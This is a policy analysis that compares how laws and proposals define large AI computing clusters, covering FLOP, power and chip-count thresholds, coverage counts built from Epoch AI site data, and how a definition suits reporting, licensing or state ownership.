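| El Capitan, a US government supercomputer | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site, January 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google's Arcola site, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colossus, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Stargate Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

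### The disputed answers

The building with 60,000 H100s reaches 0.59 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the order's threshold of 10^20, and 1.19 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is above it. Neither the order nor the draft names a format, so the owner could defend either figure. The 100,000-chip threshold avoids this problem because it fixes the format in advance. The building is also close to the 100 MW threshold. With an efficient cooling system, its facility load is about 105 MW but its IT load is only 87 MW, so it would be excluded if the threshold applied to IT load.

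The 11,000 Blackwell chips reach the threshold only at 4 bits, where their peak is 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second. At 16 bits it is 0.28 × 10^20. The same is true of a real site in Dalton, Georgia, where Globaia (2026), a website that republishes Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates, lists 12,750 Blackwell Ultra chips belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. Their peak is a third of the threshold at 16 bits and nearly twice the threshold at 4 bits. The Dalton site has an IT load of only 28 MW, which many people would not call large.

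Whether the order covers the four linked buildings depends on whether "datacenter" means a building or a campus. Meta appears to have built a nearly identical arrangement in Hillsboro, Oregon. Globaia lists four buildings there with a combined total of an estimated 123,839 H100s by November 2024, and names Meta as the likely owner. The campus reaches 1.22 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but each building reaches only 0.31 × 10^20, or 0.61 × 10^20 at 8 bits. If a data center is a building, Hillsboro was below the threshold in either format.

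This ambiguity matters less at newer sites because their buildings are larger. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Stargate Abilene has a facility load of about 147 MW. That works out to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents per building, so each one would pass the order's test by itself. Counting by building instead of by campus would change how many clusters Oracle, the owner, had to report, but not whether it had to report.

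The cryptocurrency mine fails the order's test and BIS's because mining machines barely communicate with one another and can't train AI models. It clearly passes the 100 MW test, which applies regardless of what a site does. Under S. 4214, the result depends on whether the machines sit in dense "server racks" or in tanks of liquid.

Some real sites contain both a bitcoin mine and AI chips. At Lake Mariner in New York, the operator TeraWulf had 245 MW of bitcoin mining and 22.5 MW of AI and other high-performance computing in September 2025, according to a company statement that Globaia reproduces. AI accounted for at most 8 percent of the site's power. A law with a 100 MW threshold would have covered the site because of the mine. S. 4214 would probably have covered it too, including the mine, because it groups everything that one company owns on a site.

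The 45,000 chips that only run finished models have a peak of 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, a facility load of about 120 MW and the computing capacity of about 114,000 H100s. The order is unclear about this site because it measures the peak "for training AI", which an owner could read as referring to the site's actual use. BIS's draft excludes the site if network speed means the speed of each port. That exclusion would be reasonable if only training mattered, but the owner could bring the site under the draft by replacing its network equipment. S. 4214 is clearest, since it covers the "development or operation" of AI models.

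El Capitan shows the opposite problem with S. 4214. The machine belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses it mainly for scientific simulation, including simulation of nuclear weapons. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers, puts it at 44,143 H100-equivalents and 35 MW. That is 0.44 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. If its 8-bit speed is double that, as it is on an H100, it reaches 0.87 × 10^20, which is 13 percent below the order's threshold of 10^20. Only the bill would cover it, because it draws more than 20 MW and uses liquid cooling. The bill's moratorium, which is aimed at companies like OpenAI, would therefore stop the government from upgrading one of its own scientific computers.

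### Where power and computing capacity give different rankings

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest AI sites it tracks and for four smaller ones. The figures for the large sites date from the end of November 2026, and those for the smaller ones from early September.

| Site and owner | Chips | IT load | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
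| New Carlisle, Amazon | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Meta | Nvidia | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | Nvidia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Horinger, Huawei | 154,747 Huawei Ascend 910C | 242 MW | 117,000 | 485 |
| Papillion, Google | 446,861 older TPUs | 237 MW | 101,000 | 424 |
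| Zhangbei, Alibaba | 213,211 Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 |
| Arcola, Google | 54,250 newer TPUs | 77 MW | 108,000 | 1,404 |

The four large sites that mostly use recent Nvidia chips rank in the same order by power and by computing capacity. Their computing capacity per megawatt differs by less than 10 percent, so it hardly matters which measure a law uses for them. New Carlisle, the exception among the five largest sites, ranks second by power but third by computing capacity because it uses Amazon's own chips, which do less arithmetic per megawatt.

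The differences are much larger at the smaller sites, whose chips vary more in age and design. Zhangbei has more than twice Arcola's power but less than a third of its computing capacity. Alibaba uses the H20 there, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. A 100 MW threshold covers Zhangbei but not Arcola, whose facility load is about 92 MW, while the 100,000-chip threshold does the reverse. The chip threshold classifies both sites better if the concern is what a site could train.

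An unweighted chip count would be worse than either measure. It would make Zhangbei slightly larger than Colossus was in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, even though Colossus reached 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits and had six times Zhangbei's H100-equivalent total. Papillion would outrank both because it has more than twice as many chips as either.

When performance is measured at 16-bit precision, the order's threshold is almost the same as the 100,000-chip line. The two give different results mainly when the owner can choose another number format, count each building separately, or argue that the network is too slow to qualify.

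Rankings also depend on the date. On November 6, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, but by the end of the month it had raised that estimate by 300 MW. The largest site by planned capacity is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028, although it is not among the five largest today. The largest site under a law that covers construction plans would therefore differ from the largest under a law that covers only running machines.

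### How many sites each definition covers

No public source reports how many sites meet these definitions, but Epoch AI's data are enough to estimate a rough minimum. The next table combines Epoch AI's June 2026 figures for the larger sites with the September figures that Globaia republished for the smaller ones. Each campus counts as one site. The table includes only known AI sites, so it leaves out cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers.

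| Definition | Sites, end of 2024 | Sites, September 2026 | Named owners, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, at 16 bits | 0 to 2 | About 30 | 8 |
| Order, at 8 bits | At least 6 | At least 43 | 10 |
| S. 4214 | At least 12 | At least 52 | 13 |
| 100 MW | At least 3 | At least 32 | 9 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | At least 3 | At least 30 | 8 |

The count for the end of 2024 is only "0 to 2" because the largest sites were so close to the threshold. Colossus was already running 100,000 H100s, which reach 0.989 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, about 1,100 chips short. Hillsboro passed only when counted as a campus, and Papillion was within about 1 percent of the line. BIS's September 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds is therefore more plausible than it first seems, at least for clusters. The public chip counts are also round numbers, so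 nobody outside xAI could have known which side of the line Colossus was on. By February 2025, xAI had doubled the site to 200,000 chips, which put it clearly over the threshold.

Counting at 8 bits adds Google's sites in Omaha and New Albany and one in Virginia whose chip owner Epoch AI does not name. Several of the 2024 figures are minimums because Epoch may first observe a site some time after it opens. For instance, Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, first appears in January 2025, with 58,000 H100-equivalents.

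BIS's draft has no row in the table because its count depends on how far a cluster can extend. If each campus is a cluster, the draft covers about the same sites as the order, provided their networks are fast enough. If fiber between campuses counts, each company's sites merge, and the roughly 30 sites at 16 bits become about eight or nine clusters. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five have at least one site above 100,000 H100-equivalents. The only other named owners with a site that large are CoreWeave, Huawei and SpaceXAI.

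The number of sites above the 100,000-chip line grew about tenfold in less than two years, but the number of owners grew much less. Eight named owners would still fit within BIS's old estimate of up to 15 companies. A regulator would therefore do more work tracking each company's sites than finding new companies.

The total has probably risen since September. In June, Epoch projected that about ten more sites would pass 100,000 H100-equivalents by early December, bringing the total to 40. At least one of them seems to be late. Epoch had expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 by mid-November, but it was not among the five largest at the end of the month, when the fifth-largest had 769,000.

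A law with a 100 MW threshold would cover many more sites than the 32 in the table unless it also had a test for AI. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were already at least 110 data centers of that size in 2023.

Any fixed threshold will cover more sites each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, since mid-2024, the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

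Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. Colossus 2 is already ahead of that trend, with a 16-bit peak of about 14.6 × 10^20 operations per second, roughly 1.5 times what the trend would have predicted from Colossus in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 operations per second and need 9 gigawatts. Its performance would be 200 times the order's threshold, while its power demand would be 90 times the 100 MW line.

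For their own dataset, Pilz and colleagues instead used a relative threshold, including any system that, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. That was equivalent to 2,000 H100s in March 2025 and is about 14,750 now. The threshold rises without anyone having to amend it, but an owner can't calculate it without knowing the size of the largest site, which a rival often keeps secret.

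Government systems are becoming less likely to exceed any of these thresholds. In the study, the computing power of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for government systems. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

### What the public data leave out

The counts include only the sites on Epoch AI's list, which is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten state that Epoch had identified the facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure seems to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its database. By September 2026, the database covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity across 86 sites, and the share has barely changed since.

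Doubling the site counts would not correct for the missing half, because Epoch looks mainly for sites that will have at least 100 MW of IT load when complete, and much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites. The September sites held about 13.9 million H100-equivalents. If that was 44 percent of the world's capacity, another 17.7 million were elsewhere, enough for at most 177 more sites above the 100,000-chip line. The true number is surely far lower, but the public data can't rule out several dozen. The count for S. 4214 is the least complete, because its 20 MW line is well below the size Epoch looks for.

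Public sources reveal who owns chips much better than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Regulators could therefore check their list against public data more easily under a law that added up each company's chips than under one that depended on where the chips were.

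The older study has larger gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. They still consider its overall pattern representative, in which the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power and China 15 percent.

Estimates for individual sites can also be wrong enough to change an answer in the first table. In June, Epoch AI credited Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September it had cut the figure to 31,885, which moved the site from above the 100,000-chip line to far below it. Epoch had probably revised its assumption about which chips were inside, which satellite images can't show. Power estimates are more reliable, but an error of a factor of 1.4 could still put a site estimated at 71 to 140 MW on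 the wrong side of a 100 MW line. Two of Meta's sites and one of Google's fall in that range, each with a facility load of about 105 MW.

Epoch AI's sites also don't quite match the order's legal definition of a cluster. Epoch groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a chip owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. How the buildings are grouped can change whether a site is above the 100,000-chip line. In June, Epoch listed Lake Mariner as one site with about 110,000 H100-equivalents. By September, it listed the 71,753 that belong to Core42, a cloud company from the United Arab Emirates, as a separate site. The combined site was above the line, but Core42's part alone is below it.

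Public counts can't cover lower thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals for international agreements that would license or otherwise regulate computing clusters above 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, those limits equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and clusters that size are well below what outsiders can reliably find.

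## Fitting the definition to reporting, licensing or state ownership

A building with 60,000 H100s is above or below the 2023 order's threshold depending on which number format its owner uses. Misclassifying the building does little harm under a reporting rule. But under a licensing rule, the classification determines whether the owner can start building, and under a law that transfers the largest sites to the state, it determines who owns almost $2 billion worth of chips. A definition that works for reporting can therefore be much too loose for licensing or state ownership.

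### The cost of a mistake

A law can cover a site needlessly or miss one it should have covered. The building with 60,000 H100s roughly illustrates the cost of needless coverage. Its chips would cost about $1.9 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

A needless license application costs a cluster's owner far more than a needless report, because it delays the project. BIS estimates that reporting takes 333 hours a year, which comes to about $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, less than the price of two chips. If the chips are useful for four years, the owner loses about $39 million for each month they sit idle, or $117 million for a three-month wait.

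Taking a cluster needlessly costs the state $1.9 billion for the chips alone, plus legal costs. The state gets the chips, so most of that money isn't wasted. But if it has no use for them and sells them at half price, it loses about $940 million.

Officials can weigh these costs against the cost of missing a site. Let p be the probability that the law should cover the site, N the cost of covering it needlessly, and M the cost of missing it. Coverage is worthwhile if:

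p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N ÷ (N + M)

If M is $1 billion, requiring a report is worthwhile once the probability reaches about 1 in 20,000, requiring a license at about 1 in 10, and taking over the site at about 1 in 2. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a reporting rule should cover many more sites than a licensing rule, and why the state should take over fewer sites still.

The result depends heavily on M. If missing a site could lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a license is worthwhile at about 1 in 8,500. People who disagree about the threshold often disagree about M rather than about computers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, which largely explains why they set their limit at 16 H100s.

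The harm from missing a site also depends on the type of law. Under a reporting rule, an agency can amend the definition and get the report a few months late. Under a licensing rule, a company may finish training before anyone notices, and the agency can't recall a model that people have already copied. Under state ownership, a company that stays just below the threshold could become the country's largest private developer, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying out the others.

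*What role can compute play in AI governance*, from LCFI, a research center at the University of Cambridge, recommends excluding small-scale computing and focusing hardware controls on cases that justify acting in advance. A reader of *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for avoiding human extinction from AI, suggested giving the regulator a switch to shut down AI systems and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly, which could discourage it from doing so.

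A reporting rule can include any site whose status is in doubt. It can measure computing speed in the chips' fastest number format and count all planned chips and every building on a campus. A licensing rule needs a formula that owners and their lenders can apply to the plans before construction starts. State ownership would affect so few sites that officials could inspect each one and hear the owner's objections before deciding.

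Reporting, licensing and state ownership would also require different legal powers. BIS could rely on the Defense Production Act to collect reports. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) expects that a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware would need substantial new legislation, and argues that presidents generally shouldn't create such systems by themselves. A president would have an even weaker legal case for seizing sites without a law that allowed it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't given him that power.

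### What the state would take, from whom and when

A government that takes ownership of a cluster has to list the property it is taking, although a loose description is enough for a report. A cluster usually consists of several assets, most of which are of little use alone.

| Asset | What the state would get | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network equipment | Computers that it could move | A building with enough power and cooling |
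| Building and land | Halls, cooling and backup generators | Chips, if a tenant owns them and removes them |
| Power contract and grid connection | Electricity | Everything that uses it |
| Lease on the computing capacity | Use of the cluster for a fixed period | A new contract when the lease ends |

A cluster's assets often belong to different companies. In the WhiteFibre cluster described earlier, QTS owns the two buildings, Zayo supplies the fiber between them, and WhiteFibre sells the computing power to customers. A law that made the state the owner of "the cluster" wouldn't settle which assets each company had to give up.

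The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and tenants as well as landlords can claim it. In *Almota Farmers Elevator v. United States* (1973), a company had put up buildings on land it leased from a railroad. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the buildings' market value, taking into account that the railroad would probably have renewed the lease. A company that has fitted out a rented data hall could make a similar argument.

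The user of the site may be yet another company. If the state took New Carlisle from Amazon but honored Anthropic's contract, Anthropic could keep training the same models there. If the state canceled the contract, Anthropic could copy its models, which are sets of files, to another site. A government that wants to control what developers do with a cluster might therefore achieve more by taking over the lease than by buying the building, but it would need a different law to acquire the models.

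The law must also specify when a site becomes large enough to take.

| Moment | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The owner orders the chips | The owner has spent relatively little | The site's size exists only on paper |
| Construction | Permits and satellite images can confirm the project | The state has to finish the site |
| Power-on | Inspectors can count working chips | The state pays the most, and the owner can start training immediately |

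Testing a cluster at only one moment can misclassify it, as two real sites show. A test at power-on would have missed Colossus, which was just short of the order's threshold at 16-bit precision before it doubled in size. A test based on plans would have counted chips at Cedar Rapids that weren't yet running, because that site seems to be behind schedule.

A state that wants to keep owning the largest clusters needs a budget for building new ones. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about eleven times as high in two years. A state that bought the largest cluster today and never upgraded it would then own one with about 9 percent of the largest site's capacity.

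### Plans for public ownership

Several writers have proposed public or international control of frontier AI, but they don't base it on the size of a computing cluster. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and a group of allied countries led by the United States. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, expand gradually and later absorb the remaining projects. Belfield defines frontier systems as those with training runs larger than any so far, which he put at 10^26 operations. This definition identifies which projects should join, but not which buildings or chips the partnership should own.

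Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests government-run AI development under democratic oversight, nonprofit developers, and public funds that own shares in AI companies. He doesn't specify a cluster size for any of these. He admits that his separate plan for controlling chips "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", since governments would have so much control over how people used the chips. But he considers this much safer than merging the leading AI companies with national governments, which would give states control of the most powerful AI software.

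Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralized than his own plan because it would send all frontier development through one international organization. Such a rule depends on what counts as frontier development, so its drafters would need to define a training run more urgently than a cluster.

The European Union's gigafactories have a target size of about 100,000 advanced chips each. The target is for new sites, so nobody has to decide whether an existing site with 99,000 chips should change ownership.

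### The case for covering only the largest sites

The argument for a high threshold is that frontier developers need the largest sites, governments can find them, and few companies own them.

The need for the largest sites to train frontier models has become more doubtful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4 that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks.

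A company doesn't need one of the largest sites for a training run of that size. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster with a quarter of the order's threshold, or about 25,000 H100s, could complete it in under four months:

10^26 ÷ (0.25 × 10^20 × 0.4) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another participant thought it would make secret projects easier and shorten the time that any pause in AI development could last.

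Vladimir Nesov, who also replied, was less worried. He pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so Anthropic could still have used more than 10^26 operations for its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. He added that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given model but don't eliminate it. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Both numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound.

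Kaplan himself still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending supports this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The two statements are compatible because a company also needs chips to test new algorithms, generate training data and serve its customers. The final training run may use only a small part of the total.

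Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens the case for a high threshold on each site more than it weakens the case for regulating computing power in general. A frontier company needs a lot of computing power, but not necessarily in one place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests regulating the developer as a whole, with a trigger such as its annual spending on computing or on AI research. This would cover Anthropic even though it rents New Carlisle, and even if it divided the work among several sites. But a spending test doesn't identify particular clusters, so a government would still need a definition to know which machines to inspect.

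A high threshold also covers a lot of computing that has little to do with frontier training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. That figure excludes Google and Meta, which also train frontier models but use many of their chips for other work.

The claim that governments can find the largest sites is stronger, at least when owners aren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that around a million chips may be unaccounted for, which roughly caps the size of a secret cluster, but they think hiding even 100,000 would be difficult. Secret sites are a bigger concern for a treaty between rivals than for a domestic law, because a US company that wants a grid connection, bank loans and customers can't easily hide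 a site from its own government.

But owners have more reason to avoid a law that lets the state take their property than one that only requires a report. They might build abroad, where their home government can still require them to report but can't easily seize their buildings. A takeover law could make the largest sites harder to find, or at least harder to seize.

The claim about ownership is the best supported. In September 2026, only eight named companies owned the 30 or so known sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, few enough for an agency to deal with individually. But the owner may not decide what the chips do, and a company could put each site into a separate subsidiary. A law that relies on the small number of owners needs to count a subsidiary's sites as its parent company's and require owners to name their main customers.

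Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^19 operations per second, would address part of the problem Kaplan's disclosure raises. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at models trained with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher figure could exclude capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

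Anthropic's recommendation is about models, but a similar change would lower the order's cluster threshold from 10^20 to 10^19 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the lower threshold would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, the same time a cluster at the original threshold needs for 10^26. Chaudhry suggested 10^19 in 2024 because it equals about 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest site that outsiders can reliably find. However, only 2,500 Rubin chips are needed to reach that speed at 16 bits, and they draw about 6 MW by Nvidia's specification. A license at this level would therefore have to rely on sales records as well as satellite images.

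### Proposals with several thresholds

Some proposals combine a low threshold for oversight with a higher one for prohibition. These thresholds are easy to confuse because some apply to a cluster and others to a running AI system.

Aguirre would require developers to report the computing used by any model that runs above 10^18 operations per second. Chips in a cluster with fast connections and at least that capacity would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them. He would cap the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs at 10^20 operations per second. The order's cluster threshold is the same number, but his cap doesn't limit the size of a site.

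The distinction matters for a site that serves many users. Aguirre defines the rate as the computing behind each new output in a series, divided by the time since the previous output. By this definition, a chatbot answering a million people separately could stay far below the limit. But for a model running steadily, he approximates the rate as the cluster's total speed. A chatbot running at full speed on 45,000 Blackwell chips would then reach 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, and his plan would prohibit it. He presumably didn't intend this, so the limit needs a rule for distinguishing one AI system from many copies of it.

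ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, proposes a license for cloud companies and data centers that operate above 10^17 operations per second, a threshold that clearly applies to sites. License holders would have to track their hardware and check their customers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would also require licensing from 10^17 and would set prohibition at 10^19. They list 10^19 in the same row as Aguirre's 10^20, as limits on processing speed, without distinguishing sites from running systems.

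Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips kept together outside a monitored facility. A monitored facility could be any size, even 100,000 chips, as long as inspectors could verify that the owner used them only for permitted work.

| Proposal | Threshold | H100s at 16 bits | What it governs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Chips kept together | They must be in a monitored facility |
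| ControlAI | 10^17 | 101 | Cloud companies and data centers | License |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,011 | A running model | Reports |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,011 | A cluster with fast connections | Regular permission |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | 10,110 | Processing speed | Prohibition |
| Aguirre | 10^20 | 101,100 | A running AI system | Prohibition |

Each proposal also regulates training runs, which gives another way to compare the cluster thresholds. Dividing the limit on a run by the cluster threshold, and allowing for 40 percent utilization, gives the time that an owner just below the threshold would need to reach the limit:

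- Executive Order 14110, for the 10^26 operations at which developers had to report a model: 29 days.
- Aguirre's plan, for the 10^25 at which developers must register a run: 289 days.
- ControlAI's plan, for the 10^25 at which developers need a training license: 7.9 years.
- Scher and colleagues' treaty, for the 10^24 at which it prohibits training: 5 years.

A long delay limits the harm that an owner who escapes the cluster rule can do with one cluster. The order offered little of this protection, though it only required reports. The treaty is less strict than its five years suggest, because it requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could reach in 18 days. All these times hold only if the owner doesn't combine several clusters, and training across distant sites makes combining them easier.

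Low thresholds also cover many ordinary users. Aguirre says 10^18 operations per second corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s, which together cost about $5 million. The H100 figure matches the chip's 16-bit speed and the B200 figure its 4-bit speed, so his example uses two number formats. At 4 bits, 29 Rubin chips, less than half a rack, reach 10^18. Three reach ControlAI's threshold of 10^17, so a small company could need a license for a single server.

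### Keeping the threshold up to date

A fixed threshold is simple, and builders can plan around it years in advance. But it gradually stops matching its purpose, and whether it becomes too high or too low depends on that purpose.

Suppose a law set its threshold at 10^20. If record cluster capacity doubles every seven months, lawmakers who wanted to keep covering only the largest sites would have to raise the threshold about 35-fold in three years, to 3.5 × 10^21. But if they wanted to cover any cluster that could train a model as capable as those of the first year, they would have to lower it as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall to 6.4 × 10^18 in three years, about 550 times lower than the raised threshold.

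Algorithms for language models may now be improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the error OpenAI's models make when predicting code they haven't seen, which has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that tests of the models' abilities don't show an equivalent acceleration. Larger training runs can also reduce the error, so its decline doesn't directly measure how quickly a cluster threshold should fall.

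Lawmakers could let an agency revise the number instead of predicting these trends. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went further and set no number. It let the Atomic Energy Commission decide by rule which equipment counted as a "production facility". Equipment qualified if the commission determined that it could make enough special nuclear material, such as plutonium, to be "of significance to the common defense and security", or could make it in a way that affected public health and safety. The commission's rules listed specific types of reactors and processing plants, with exceptions for laboratory-scale work.

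The act used the same definition to decide ownership. It made the commission the sole owner of production facilities, except for those it licensed and some used for research. A research facility was exempt if the commission judged that it couldn't make enough material for an atomic weapon within a reasonable time. An AI law could similarly let an agency decide which clusters could train a dangerous model within, say, six months.

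The comparison is limited because nuclear physicists knew roughly how much plutonium a weapon needed, whereas nobody knows how many operations a dangerous AI model needs, and the number falls as algorithms improve. This is a good reason for flexibility, but it also gives the agency less evidence to justify its decision. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. The Court still accepts that Congress can delegate a definition to an agency, so an AI law should do this explicitly.

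An agency can also fail to act, as BIS did when it never finished its cluster rule. The law could therefore set a starting threshold, a deadline for each review and a duty to publish the reasons. The order set a starting threshold but gave no deadline for the regular updates it required.

Another option is to define "large" as a share of the largest site's capacity, as Pilz and colleagues did for their dataset. At 10 percent, the cutoff in late November 2026 would have been about 147,500 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. Colossus, at its March 2025 size of 200,000, would have been above the cutoff. If the largest site's capacity continued to double every seven months, Colossus would fall below the cutoff about three months later, even if it kept all its chips.

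A relative threshold suits a law about the biggest companies better than a law about dangerous capabilities. Under a relative threshold, one company could free its rivals from regulation by building an enormous site. An agency would also have to publish the current threshold, perhaps every six months.

A law could also cover a fixed number of the largest sites, such as the top ten. This is useful for a state with a fixed budget for buying sites or an agency with few inspectors. But the cutoff can be arbitrary. In Epoch AI's November figures, Meta's Prometheus ranked fourth with 770,000 H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta ranked fifth with 769,000. A law that nationalized the top four would take Meta's site and leave Microsoft's because of a difference of about 0.1 percent, far smaller than the likely error in either estimate.

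Under a top-N rule, an owner also can't tell from its own plans whether it needs a license, because a rival might finish a larger site first or cancel one. A fixed threshold with scheduled revisions is more practical, since the owner can calculate whether it needs a license before ordering any chips.

### Sites just below the threshold

Any threshold gives owners a reason to build slightly below it, and that reason is stronger the more the law requires of them. Few owners would leave out thousands of chips to avoid $50,000 of paperwork. But a three-month wait for a license uses up about 6 percent of a four-year useful life, so an owner planning a site less than 6 percent above the threshold might do better to shrink it. An owner who would otherwise lose the site to the state might shrink it much further.

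A lower threshold for reporting than for licensing would help regulators deal with clusters built just below the licensing limit. If clusters above 10^19 operations per second need a license, owners could be required to report any cluster above half that speed, along with any plans to expand it. Officials would then see if many sites stopped at 95 percent of the limit. They could also add up the clusters that one company controls, so that it couldn't avoid licensing by splitting its computing between two sites at 60 percent of the limit each. Phasing in requirements as a cluster grows, for example through more frequent inspections, would further reduce the temptation to stay below the limit.

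When a site falls below the threshold, the official response should depend on the reason. If an agency raises the threshold because newer sites are larger, an old cluster can still do everything it did before. It may no longer need a license if the law targets the largest sites, but it probably should still need one if the law targets dangerous capabilities. If the owner has removed chips, officials need to know where they went before closing the file, since a buyer may be using them to assemble a new cluster. If the owner has only disconnected some cables, the site could return to its old size in a day, so a license should stay in force for a minimum period, such as a year.

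State ownership doesn't end when a site becomes relatively small. The government would have to choose between upgrading the site, using it for other research and selling it. A sale could put tens of thousands of usable chips back on the market, so the law should specify in advance who may buy them and whether the former owner has the first option to buy.
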